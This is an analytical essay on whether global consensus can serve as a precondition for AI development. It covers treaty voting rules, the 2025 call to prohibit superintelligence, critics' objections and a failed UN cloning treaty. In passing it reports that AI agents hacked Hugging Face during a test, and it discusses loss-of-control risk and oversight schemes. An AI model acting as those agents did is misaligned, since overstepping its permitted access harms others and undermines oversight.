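# Making global ethical consensus a precondition for AI development

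## What it means to make agreement a condition

A consensus condition is a rule that something may not happen until a named group agrees to it. Scientists, campaigners and governments sometimes propose such conditions for a technology. For artificial intelligence (AI), the condition may require scientists to agree that a system is safe, the public to agree that they want it, or states to agree on which uses are ethically acceptable. A prominent example is the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability at essentially all cognitive tasks) until experts and the public agree. Hardin (2026) gives the call in full in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*.

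Whether such a condition can be met depends a great deal on how it is drafted. Taken literally, a requirement that AI wait until the world agrees on its acceptable uses could probably never be met, but hardly any real condition demands that everyone agree about everything. Even groups that disagree deeply can satisfy a condition if it is loose enough, while a strict one can go unmet for decades among groups that nearly agree.

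### The five parts of a condition

Anyone drafting a consensus condition has to settle five things: what people must agree on, who must agree, how much agreement is enough, who declares that agreement has been reached, and what people may do until then (the default).

The history of the Arms Trade Treaty, which sets standards for international transfers of conventional weapons, shows how much these choices matter. In 2009 the UN General Assembly decided to call a conference to write the treaty. The states attending had to agree on a text, and they could adopt it only by consensus. If they failed, the default was that each state would go on trading arms under its own laws. By March 2013 almost 180 countries were more or less satisfied with the draft, according to Tim Caughley of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research on the blog Disarmament Insight (2013). Iran, North Korea and Syria objected,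 and the conference's president ruled that there was no consensus. A few days later 64 countries put the same draft before the General Assembly, which can decide by vote. It passed by 154 to 3, with 23 abstentions and the same three states voting against it.

People tend to confuse several standards of agreement. Unanimity means every party says yes. Diplomatic consensus, the usual standard in disarmament talks, is weaker. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026) cites the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which defines consensus as "the absence of any formal objection". A state can dislike a text, put its reservations on the record and still let it through. But a single objection blocks the text, so each state holds a veto in practice. According to the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, roughly 80% of General Assembly resolutions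 pass by consensus, though the resolutions are non-binding recommendations.

A supermajority is a fixed share well above half. Under the UN General Assembly's *Rules of Procedure*, decisions on important questions require two-thirds of the members "present and voting", and abstaining members count as not voting.

Expert consensus and public approval are harder to define than agreement among states, because no list settles whose agreement counts. The political scientist Douglas Rae opened *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice* (1969) by asking how many members must agree before a community imposes a policy, but he assumed that the community had already decided who takes part. States are easy to list, since the UN has 193 members. But somebody must decide whether a chip designer or a moral philosopher counts as an expert, and what share of experts makes a consensus.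 Somebody must also decide which country's public has to approve, and whether an opinion poll is enough to establish approval.

The effect of a consensus rule also depends on how the chair interprets it. At the 2010 climate conference in Cancun, the Mexican foreign minister, who was presiding, overruled Bolivia's explicit objection and declared consensus to loud applause. At the arms trade conference, Mexico used the same reasoning as a participant, arguing that the UN had no established definition of consensus and that an overwhelming majority was ready to adopt the text. Russia called this a manipulation, and the president ruled that one state could block adoption. DIPublico's *What is the Meaning of “Consensus” in International Decision Making?* compares the two rulings and shows the difficulty of choosing a rule. If a single objection cannot block a decision, somebody has to decide how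 many can, and setting a fixed number turns the process into a vote. If nobody sets a number, a chair may well take an objection from a great power more seriously than one from Bolivia.

### Permission and restriction

A holdout is a party that blocks agreement by withholding its consent, out of conviction or to gain something. This keeps the default in place. Under the same voting rule, a holdout can prolong a ban if agreement is needed to permit an activity, or prolong the activity if agreement is needed to restrict it.

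Town planning offers a clear example of agreement to permit. A zoning ordinance restricts what owners may do with their land. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a chapter of James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), describes how in some towns an owner who wants an exception needs the consent, spoken or tacit, of at least four-fifths of the neighbouring owners. If more than a fifth object, the restrictions stay in place.

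The Conference on Disarmament, the UN's standing forum for negotiating arms treaties, requires consensus to open talks on a new restriction, whereas a precondition for AI would require consensus before development. Ebo and Prizeman report that the Conference has held no substantive negotiations for more than 25 years. One state's opposition can be enough to block talks. Other states that share its view can let it take the blame, so an outsider cannot easily tell how many are opposed. Meanwhile, the limits that a new treaty might have placed on weapons are not in effect.

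A proposal to hold back AI until the world agrees on its uses would require states to agree twice, first to impose a ban and then to lift it. No worldwide ban on AI exists, so each holdout would keep development going while states negotiated one. Once a ban was in force, each holdout would keep development stopped. People who object that a consensus condition means indefinite delay are assuming that the ban already exists. Until it does, the more likely failure is that states never agree to impose one.

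Outvoting reluctant states can produce a treaty, but it can't bind them to it. As Caughley points out on Disarmament Insight, a treaty binds only the states that expressly consent to it, usually by ratifying. The Arms Trade Treaty received 154 votes, but those votes put no obligation on Iran, North Korea or Syria.

### The arithmetic of 193 states

A simple calculation illustrates how much the threshold matters. Suppose each of the UN's 193 members agrees to a proposal with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all of them agree is *p*^193. If every member votes, a two-thirds rule requires 129 yes votes, and the chance of reaching that threshold is the sum, for *k* from 129 to 193, of the binomial probability that exactly *k* states agree.

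| Chance that each state agrees | All 193 agree | At least 129 agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | practically zero | about 3% |
| 0.70 | practically zero | about 85% |
| 0.95 | about 1 in 20,000 | practically certain |
| 0.99 | about 14% | practically certain |

States would have a 50% chance of agreeing unanimously only if each were about 99.6% likely to agree. They would usually meet a two-thirds requirement even if each were only 70% likely to agree.

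These figures are not forecasts, mainly because states follow allies, neighbours and regional groups rather than deciding independently. If the 193 states acted as ten unified blocs, each 95% likely to agree, the chance of unanimity would rise from 1 in 20,000 to about 60%.

Letting states stay silent also makes consensus easier to reach. Suppose each state has a 5% chance of disliking a text, but only one in ten of those that dislike it would formally object. Each state then has a 99.5% chance of letting the text through, and diplomatic consensus has roughly a 38% chance. Abstentions similarly help a text pass a vote, because they reduce the number of yes votes needed for a two-thirds majority. In the arms trade vote, 157 states voted yes or no, and two-thirds of that is 105, compared with 129 if all 193 UN members had voted.

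Bargaining is harder to quantify. States that want an agreement can offer a reluctant one money, technology or an exemption (economists call these side payments), and if the agreement is worth enough to its supporters, they may be able to win everyone's consent this way. But requiring unanimity also changes how the parties behave. In another chapter, *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, Buchanan and Tullock observe that under unanimity each voter has a monopoly on something essential, his own consent, and can try to extract the entire benefit of the deal in exchange for it. Even a party willing to agree therefore has a reason to feign reluctance. Buchanan and Tullock expected unanimous agreement to be almost impossible in large groups. The problem shrinks fast with a lower threshold, because the others can turn to someone else when one voter asks too much.

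Caughley argues that in diplomacy, too, even a remote possibility of a vote improves the compromise. The United States had wanted the consensus rule in the arms trade talks so that it could block a treaty that did not meet its needs, and he leaves open whether it would have joined without that rule. But a rule that allows voting is not always enough. Review conferences of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can vote after a 48-hour pause, yet Ebo and Prizeman find that states have never adopted a decision this way, because most think an outcome without consensus would be politically weak.

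Even after all these corrections, the voting rule still determines which state is decisive. If the 193 states are ranked from most to least willing, the outcome depends on the 129th under a two-thirds rule with everyone voting, and on the least willing state under unanimity.

### The cost of deciding and the cost of being outvoted

There are still reasons to want a rule this hard to satisfy. Buchanan and Tullock imagine a person choosing in advance how many members, *K*, of a group of *N* must agree before the group acts. She does not know which side of future disputes she will be on. Her external costs, *C*(*K*), are what she expects to lose through decisions that others take against her interest. These fall as *K* rises and reach zero at unanimity, because she would veto anything that harmed her. Her decision costs, *D*(*K*), are the time and effort of reaching agreement, including the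 value of good bargains that the group fails to reach. These rise with *K*, and rise steeply near unanimity. She should pick the *K* that minimizes *C*(*K*) + *D*(*K*).

This reasoning gives no special status to a simple majority, and no single threshold suits every subject. For most public business, the best threshold is short of unanimity. But when a decision could severely harm someone, the external costs she faces stay high until almost everybody has to agree, so it is rational for her to accept a lot of bargaining in return for protection. This is a serious argument for a demanding condition on AI, because someone who believes that a system might kill her will take little comfort in the approval of two-thirds of other people.

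Rae replies in *The Limits of Consensual Decision* (1975) that unanimity protects some people at the expense of others. When a group disagrees, policy either changes or stays as it is, and Rae cites a remark by Robert Dahl and Charles Lindblom that government inaction is as much a choice of policy as action. Under unanimity, a person who likes the current policy can keep it with her vote alone, while a person who suffers from it needs everyone's vote to change it. In Rae's example, a man may keep his twenty-seventh fur coat unless he chooses to give it up, no matter what it could have bought for someone else's sick child. Rae concludes that consent from everyone is logically unattainable, because in any real disagreement somebody ends up living under an outcome she did not accept.

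Requiring unanimity on AI burdens some people without their consent, whichever way the default is set. If permission requires unanimity, people the technology would have helped must live under the ban, and if restriction requires it, people who fear the technology must live with the risk. Buchanan and Tullock's *The Rule of Unanimity* treats a failure to act together as a failure to remove an external cost, but recognizing that cost gives the people who bear it no way to win the others' agreement.

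Rae's logic seems right, but a rule that favours the status quo can still be sensible where wrongly allowing something would be irreversible and wrongly delaying it would not. Supporters of the rule then have to argue directly that wrongly allowing it is the worse mistake. The default also need not be the status quo. Rae notes that the economist Knut Wicksell wanted to require unanimity to continue public spending as well as to increase it, so that spending would lapse unless everyone agreed to renew it.

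### Agreement without shared reasons

In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) argued that people can often agree on a rule while disagreeing about the reasons for it, which he called incompletely theorised agreement. One person wants to protect endangered species out of duty to nature, another for the sake of stable ecosystems, and a third because an obscure plant may yield a medicine, but all three can support the same statute. Similarly, drivers can accept a 60 mph speed limit without any theory of criminal punishment. This matters for the acceptable uses of AI, where agreement looks hopeless partly because people's moral views differ and show no sign of converging.

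Sunstein's most telling case is the United States Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for criminal sentences. Some people urged them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but the members disagreed on the ranking. Others urged them to set sentences by their deterrent effect, but the evidence wasn't detailed enough. So the commission dropped both theories and started from the average sentences judges had been handing down, departing from them where it could give a specific reason.

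Sunstein distinguishes particular agreements from agreement on a principle whose application remains in dispute. For example, people agree that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion. A declaration that AI must serve humanity would be an abstract agreement of this kind, easy to sign but of little use in deciding whether a given system may operate. A rule that no AI system may launch a nuclear weapon would be a particular agreement, and a pacifist and a general could both sign it. Stix and Maas (2021) applied the idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap*, proposing that scholars worried about present harms and those worried about long-term ones could cooperate on selected policy projects while keeping their separate outlooks.

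Sunstein did not claim that such agreements are always good, and he allowed that the sentencing commission may have built old ignorance or prejudice into its averages. A more important limit for AI is that he developed the idea chiefly for judges, who have to decide the case before them however much they disagree. States negotiating over AI can leave without agreeing on a rule, and a government that wants the weapon or the market may prefer to have no rule, whatever reasons the others offer for accepting one.

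## The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until experts and the public agree

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that has campaigned on the dangers of powerful technologies since 2014, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The one-sentence statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, not to be lifted before there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in".

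FLI was inconsistent about what it wanted to prohibit. The statement's web page defines superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. Hardin's definition in the press release is broader, covering AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. A system that outperforms every human at mathematics, programming and law could meet the second definition but not the first.

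### Who signed, and for what reasons

The early signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies today's AI, along with Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, former Irish president Mary Robinson and Prince Harry. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, also signed. So did the head of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, according to the host of *Superintelligence*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode about the statement. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, wrote in its AI Safety Newsletter that no broader group had ever signed an open letter on AI safety. The Center counted over 50,000 names, and FLI's website later showed 134,015.

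These people signed for different reasons. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and co-founder of FLI, talked to many of the first signatories and described their motives in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate hosted by Liron Shapira. Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who had chaired the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, saw a machine that escapes control as a threat to national security. Bannon worried that AI would make workers obsolete and leave them living on handouts. Religious leaders feared for human dignity, and some objected to atheists building a god.

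This is an incompletely theorised agreement. It helped FLI collect signatures but would be less useful for ending a ban, because people with different objections need different things before they change their minds. Proof that engineers can control a superintelligence might satisfy Mullen, but it would not address Bannon's concern about workers losing their jobs. The quotations Hardin collected for the press release already differ. Bengio talked about how to "safely advance toward superintelligence", while the actor Stephen Fry considered it uncontrollable by definition. If Fry is right, scientists could never truthfully declare the first condition met.

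### The six-month pause of 2023

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* had asked for something much easier to check. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not stop by themselves. During the pause, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols for outside auditors to enforce.

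Critics asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) answered that most researchers accept training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a good proxy for its power, so a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold. Anyone with access to the training records could then check whether the pause had begun, and anyone could check whether its minimum length had passed.

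It was less clear when the pause should end. The signatories also wrote that labs should develop powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive", and FLI's staff admitted that the governance work they had in mind would take longer than six months. They added that they did not think full consensus on all the difficult issues was possible. FLI did not contradict itself in 2025, because broad consensus on safety alone is a weaker demand. But it had dropped the fixed time limit and kept a condition that nobody could check.

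No major lab observed the pause. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that he thought the 2023 letter was deeply flawed and declined to sign it, but was glad it existed. He now thinks he was wrong to be glad, because opponents have used the letter for years to mock anyone who mentions the dangers of advanced AI. He did sign the 2025 statement. By his reading, FLI was now asking that nobody take a step with a substantial chance of directly producing superintelligence under anything like present conditions, and was no longer asking anyone to stop building ordinary AI.

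### Two conditions without a judge

FLI made a reasonable start on one of the five things a consensus condition has to settle, which is what people must agree on. FLI requires scientists to agree that superintelligence "will be done" safely, which is stricter than agreeing that it can be. They might accept that a safe method exists and still doubt that a company in a hurry would follow it. FLI is less clear about what the public must buy into. People could welcome superintelligence in principle but reject the company or government about to build it.

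The other parts are mostly undefined. FLI did not say which scientists count. Many of the people who know most about frontier AI work for the companies that want to build superintelligence, and some researchers doubt that it is possible. FLI also did not say which country's public has to approve, or what share of either group would make a consensus "broad" or buy-in "strong". Nobody is appointed to judge whether the conditions are met, so a president whose favored domestic company was ready to build superintelligence could announce that the experts agreed, and opponents could name professors who disagreed.

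No prohibition is in force, so the two conditions do not yet restrict anyone. If governments impose a prohibition, both conditions must be met before it is lifted, under the call's wording. The call would still allow governments to keep the prohibition in place after that.

FLI chose to require public agreement as well as expert agreement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has also drafted a treaty to halt superintelligence development, sets a similar condition in its essay *The Problem*, but requires only scientific consensus that humanity can build superintelligence without destroying itself. Requiring public agreement too makes FLI's rule more democratic and harder to satisfy.

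### What the poll measured

FLI released a US poll with the statement. Hardin reported that 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and that 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. According to the pollster Bryson Gillette's report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the firm surveyed 2,000 adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, reaching them by text message and through a panel. It weighted the answers to match the population and gave a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points.

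The 64% combines two groups who want different things, as this breakdown shows. Bryson Gillette reported the 30%, the 16% and the combined totals. The figures marked "about" come from subtraction.

| Position on superhuman AI | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| Nobody should ever develop it | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that it is safe and controllable | about 34% |
| Ambiguous, in the pollster's classification | 16% |
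| Develop it through normal business processes | about 11% |
| Develop it as quickly as possible | 5% |
| Unclassified | about 4% |

Only about a third of respondents chose a position resembling the statement. Nearly as many rejected superintelligence outright. If they meant it, no scientific consensus would change their minds, and public approval could never rise above 70%. It is unclear whether that would count as strong buy-in.

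The 5% is a doubtful measure of support for the status quo. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) justified the "status quo" label on the grounds that the leading companies openly say they are racing. But the 11% who preferred normal business processes could fairly say that they had also chosen the status quo. When Tegmark told Shapira's audience that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, he counted those people on his side, along with everyone who was ambiguous or unclassified.

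Respondents also answered only after reading a briefing, which told them that superhuman AI would far exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, that it might follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, and that proponents promise enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks. This is a reasonable way to ask about something unfamiliar, but it measures what people think after an explanation that most voters haven't had. Some views also seem to be weakly held. Among people working in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, yet heavily regulated development was even more popular, so at least a few must have supported both.

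One result does help FLI. Opposition to superhuman AI rose with knowledge, the reverse of what we would expect if it came from ignorance. Of the respondents who knew most about what current AI can do, 72% wanted superhuman AI either never or only after proof of safety, compared with 49% of those who knew least. When it came to who should judge, respondents ranked international scientific organisations first, national regulators a close second and the companies fourth. FLI could have included this preference in its statement. However, the poll covered only one country, and a superintelligence would affect people in every country.

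### The complaint about vagueness

Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, became the statement's most persistent critic. In the debate with Tegmark, he argued that a ban would need a statutory definition, and that any workable definition would cover systems people want. He imagined an AI that has solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, speeds up several sciences, and codes and reasons about law better than anyone alive. Ball expected such a system by about 2030 and did not think it would be inherently dangerous. He predicted that in practice officials would let one more generation of models through and then ban the next because it seemed too scary.

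Tegmark replied that the vagueness was "not a bug, but a feature". He had argued online that people who wanted to ban child labour established that the public wanted a ban before defining "child" or "labour", and that experts worked out the details afterwards. Zvi reports a similar defence from the blogger Scott Alexander, who argued that a short declaration can create common knowledge, meaning that people who oppose something also know how many others oppose it, and that this makes it safer for politicians to act. FLI's staff wrote on the statement's page that its aim was to create common knowledge.

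That seems a good answer to the demand for a definition of superintelligence, but it is a weaker defence of the exit condition, because campaigners against child labour did not promise to allow it again once experts and the public agreed. Ball told his critics that he would have stayed silent if FLI had simply written that nobody should ever build superintelligence, and that the "until proven safe" part was what concerned him. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, because he had assumed the clause was a concession to people like Ball. Supporters thought the clause was the moderate part of the proposal, but Ball, its chief critic, found it unworkable. Zvi doubts that Ball would really have kept quiet without it.

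A reader commenting on Zvi's post asked whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met the call's criteria. If every moral panic counts as a lack of buy-in, probably none has. Cars and phones now have overwhelming public support, but they gained it after people had used them for years, and a ban on development would prevent that use.

### Proving safety before anyone may build

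Ball's practical objection was that researchers can establish whether a superintelligence is safe only by building it, or at least large parts of it, and studying it under constraint. A ban that waits for evidence of safety would then prevent anyone from collecting that evidence.

Tegmark answered that governments should put the burden of proof on the builder, as regulators do with medicines. He cited nuclear power, where by his account a company must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it may start construction. He and three graduate students had similarly estimated, without building a superintelligence, how often a popular plan for controlling one would fail. The plan uses weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones in stages, and in their most optimistic scenario it failed 92% of the time.

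But reactor designers know how pumps and valves fail, and Ball made the same point about aircraft. Aviation regulators ask a manufacturer for positive evidence about a plane's parts, down to the chemistry of the turbine blades, rather than proof that the plane will never crash. Nobody has an equivalent list for a system that can do almost anything. Although he signed, Zvi doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe, and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level.

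An acceptable level of risk can be a number, so it differs from scientific consensus as a condition for lifting the ban. Scientists can agree on a risk estimate and still disagree about whether it is low enough. A ban could also allow experiments on weaker systems if someone set a limit on their capability. FLI's sentence doesn't set one, and Ball's objection is strongest if officials set it too low.

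### Who would enforce it

Ball argued that if only an approved group may study superintelligence, that group has a monopoly, perhaps as a global cartel of governments. He feared tyranny more than losing a race with China. He described a society in which a few people control the decisive tool of violence, a protected middle class lives off its legal privileges, and a large underclass has little say over anything. He thought licensing regimes could make this outcome substantially more likely. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, endorsed Ball's criticism and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter.

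Zvi complained that Ball and Krishnan offered only two choices: superintelligence as soon as someone can build it, or a world body with essentially unchecked power. Other defenders pointed out that governments already ban dangerous technologies without such a body. Tegmark told Ball that he is not allowed to start new plutonium research in his own MIT laboratory, however careful he promises to be. He also expected China to cooperate because, he argued, the Communist Party would never let a company build something that might overthrow it.

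The plutonium comparison shows that one state can restrict its own laboratories without becoming a tyranny, but it is weaker evidence that a rule could hold in every state at once. The host of Cognitive Revolution, who had signed the statement, conceded that a ban in only one country carries competitive risks that its supporters cannot easily dismiss.

Ball and Tegmark disagree largely because they differ on how likely disaster is. When asked for the chance of an extinction-scale catastrophe if governments add no more regulation, Ball said about 0.01%, though he later said he had made the figure up on the spot. Tegmark put the chance of losing control above 90% if nothing like a drug regulator for AI exists. If Ball's estimate is right, even a small risk of an oppressive enforcer outweighs the benefit of a ban, whereas if Tegmark's is right, almost any enforcer would be an improvement. Arguments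 about how to design institutions are therefore unlikely to resolve their disagreement.

### Is long delay a fault or the purpose?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, made the most detailed case that waiting leads to more deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that went well might cure disease and reverse ageing. Bostrom therefore compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery considered by a patient with a fatal heart condition, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

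His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any *x* below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on the assumed medical gains. If superintelligence raised the expected 40 years only to 60, the limit would be about 33%.

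Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI want a worldwide ban, but they do not think the only options are to build superintelligence now or never. Their reply, *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, says they would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never built such minds, and that they want time to do the job properly. This answers Bostrom's first model but not his second, in which people can wait while safety research lowers the risk. Under that second model, the best choice in most cases is to wait a few years at most. On his figures, if the risk is 20%, another year of waiting is worth it only if research cuts the risk by about two percentage points in that year.

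Bostrom's model and FLI's condition lead to opposite conclusions when safety research stalls. In the model, slow progress is usually a reason to launch sooner, because waiting adds little safety while people keep dying. Never launching is the best choice only if the initial risk is extremely high and research achieves almost nothing. Under FLI's condition, the ban stays in place as long as progress is slow. People who accept Bostrom's premises will call that a fault, but those who think an unsolved control problem means death for everyone will say the ban is working as intended.

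Bostrom admits that those premises are narrow. He counts only the interests of people alive now, and he notes that his earlier work found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if future generations count too. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, he added that the best timeline all things considered would depend on other important factors. His case against an open-ended ban is strongest for elderly people who care mainly about people alive now, and many voters fit that description.

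Bostrom would move quickly to the threshold of superintelligence and then pause briefly before full deployment. Michael Dickens (2026) disagrees in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*. He accepts that an immediate pause would be hard to negotiate and enforce, but expects one at human level to be harder still, so a plan to pause later may lead to no pause at all. Opinion among people worried about AI was also moving against a pause. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, another forum essay from 2026, says a pause or slowdown had become fairly likely after a string of incidents, but its author had gone from advocating a pause to being more wary of one.

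Bostrom also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good, for example if a brief moratorium hardens into a permanent ban. Some signatories would not see that as a failure. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, called superintelligent machines immoral and completely unnecessary, and Fry thought them a frontier too far. Tegmark has no objection to building superintelligence eventually, but he told Ball that humanity would be much better off building it safely in 20 years than rushing to build it in three, and that controllable AI tools could cure diseases in the meantime. The critics are right that the wording allows indefinite delay, which some supporters want and others would accept to avoid something worse.

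### What FLI asked for in September 2026

In 2025 Zvi argued that a reasonable version of the prohibition would hardly affect AI development for the next few years, at least if the critics were right that superintelligence was not close. Within a year FLI was campaigning against work already under way. In the summer of 2026, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI test. On 24 September, during the opening week of the UN General Assembly, FLI's chief executive, Anthony Aguirre (2026), issued a list of demands in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*. That same week, 22 countries declared that AI must stay under human control, and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it.

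Aguirre wanted every country to do four things at once:

- license AI systems, making companies guarantee before development and again before release that each one is controllable and safe;
- hold AI companies liable for harm, and executives criminally liable if the harm is significant;
- halt the development of the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems;
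- shut companies out of the market if they cannot meet basic safety requirements.

Licensing specifies much of what the 2025 statement left open. A regulator decides on one system at a time, and a company may not build without a licence. Tegmark had already moved in this direction when he debated Ball, proposing that the law list unacceptable harms and never mention superintelligence. Ball remarked at the end that Tegmark had spent little time defending the statement itself, and said he might have supported a call for guarantees based on testing, depending on the details.

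Aguirre's licence lacks a test, since nobody can literally guarantee that a superintelligence is safe. If regulators defined the guarantee as a maximum risk and a method for estimating it, as in Tegmark's reactor example, licensing would become a measurable trigger. If they instead granted a licence only when most experts were satisfied, the consensus condition would remain, and an official would administer it.

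Liability needs no prior agreement about safety, since a court can establish after the fact that a system caused harm. But it is useless as protection against extinction, as Tegmark pointed out when he asked Ball whom the company would pay if everyone were dead. A single large country can impose exclusion from its market without waiting for other countries to agree, although foreign companies willing to give up that market could carry on.

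The halt to recursive self-improvement is closest to the 2025 statement, and Aguirre set no condition for ending it. Four days later, FLI's policy director, Mark Brakel (2026), made a milder demand that included one in *We must pressure AI companies*. He wanted countries to press companies to limit their use of recursive self-improvement until researchers had done the work to make it safe, but he did not say who would decide that they had. The limit would also have to define what counts as recursive self-improvement, since Ball had pointed out that people have always used iron to make better iron and computers to make better computers. Tegmark answered that humans had always been in the loop. Inspectors could at least check whether people still approve each step. Brakel welcomed an offer by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to accept on-site inspectors, and he asked governments to fund hardware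 that could verify a future deal between the United States and China.

The demand for public buy-in had disappeared, and neither Aguirre nor Brakel asked for a vote or a poll before a regulator could issue a licence. Other campaigners still wanted an outright ban. That same week, Andrea Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) urged governments to prohibit superintelligence without waiting for another warning shot. The Future of Life Institute stayed focused on self-improvement, and in November it published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), aimed at a single company.

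## The failed United Nations treaty on human cloning

Before governments could prohibit superintelligence, they would have to agree that they want to. They agreed almost at once that they wanted to prohibit human cloning, before anyone had cloned a person, but three and a half years of talks at the United Nations still produced no treaty.

The talks grew out of the birth of Dolly, a lamb that scientists at the Roslin Institute in Edinburgh cloned in 1996 from a cell of an adult ewe. The Stanford law professor Henry Greely (2020), in *Human reproductive cloning*, describes how they removed the nucleus from a sheep's egg, fused the egg with the adult cell, used electricity to start it dividing and implanted the embryo in another sheep. They succeeded after about 250 failures. In principle, scientists could do the same with a human egg. In reproductive cloning, a doctor would implant the embryo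 in a woman, who would give birth to a child with the same genes as the person who supplied the cell. In research cloning, also called therapeutic cloning, scientists break up the embryo in the laboratory after five or six days to obtain stem cells, which can grow into any tissue and which the cell donor's immune system should accept. Because this destroys the embryo, people who believe that human life begins at fertilisation consider it at least as bad as reproductive cloning.

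### A narrow ban or a total one

News of Dolly broke in February 1997, and governments hurried to ban human cloning or to announce that they already had. That November UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a declaration that reproductive cloning should not be permitted. The Council of Europe, an organisation of European states that drafts human rights treaties, followed two months later with a protocol against it. Neither was a worldwide ban. Meanwhile two fertility doctors, Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos, promised a cloned baby within two years. The Raëlians, a religious group who believe that aliens created humanity, founded Clonaid to make one.

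In 2001 France and Germany asked the UN for a binding treaty against reproductive cloning alone. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003), they left out research cloning because they knew a broader ban could not win the effective consensus a UN treaty needs. In December the General Assembly set up a committee, open to every member state, to consider the idea.

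Support for the narrow ban soon weakened. In *Negotiating the UN Declaration on Human Cloning* (2006), Mahnoush Arsanjani, who worked in the UN's legal office, counts ten states that sponsored the 2001 resolution and later opposed its approach, including Italy, Spain, Nigeria and Uganda. Spain and the United States proposed banning both kinds of cloning, and in April 2003 Costa Rica submitted a draft treaty that would do so.

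They objected partly on principle. If the law lets a laboratory make a cloned embryo but forbids anyone to implant it, the embryo can only be destroyed. In *Franco-German Partial-Cloning Ban Faces Broad Opposition at UN*, C-Fam, a group that campaigns for a total ban, quotes an American delegate who called producing embryos for that purpose "an equal affront to human life and dignity".

The objection was also tactical. France and Germany had suggested banning reproductive cloning first and dealing with research cloning in a second treaty. The New Atlantis, a journal that favoured a total ban, argued that once states had banned reproductive cloning, which they all opposed, there would never be enough support for the second treaty. This was probably true, and it gave supporters of a total ban a reason to refuse consent to a measure they agreed with.

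Belgium took up the narrow proposal and tried to accommodate every side. Every state would have to ban reproductive cloning but could choose to ban, suspend or regulate research cloning. Even this was a concession by Britain, which had wanted to leave research cloning entirely to national law. Other delegates suggested letting each country's own law define "human being", as the European protocol does, but the supporters of a total ban refused.

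### One vote in November 2003

The United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*, a chronology of the talks, lists 45 sponsors for the Costa Rican resolution and 14 for the Belgian one. On 6 November 2003 the General Assembly's legal committee, on which every member state sits, was due to consider both. Iran, speaking for the Organization of the Islamic Conference, moved to postpone the matter for two years because there was no consensus. The motion passed 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions.

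The vote was formally about timing, but it split the sponsors of the two texts. All 14 sponsors of the Belgian text voted to postpone, and none of the 45 sponsors of the Costa Rican text did. According to The New Atlantis, the Costa Rican text had been on the verge of passing. If so, Belgium's allies gave up their own proposal for the time being to stop the other. In the United Nations record of the debate, India's delegate said that all states wanted to ban reproductive cloning and disagreed only on how. Nigeria's delegate recalled that the committee had already postponed the question by a year in 2002, and asked whether a four-year delay would come next.

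In December the supporters of a total ban planned to force a second vote in the full Assembly. Delegates avoided the vote by agreeing to revisit the subject after one year instead of two, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *UN to revisit cloning in one year*.

Winning in November would have achieved little for the supporters of a total ban. A majority could have told negotiators to draft their treaty, but Britain, China, Japan and Belgium, which wanted to keep research cloning possible, would presumably have stayed out of it.

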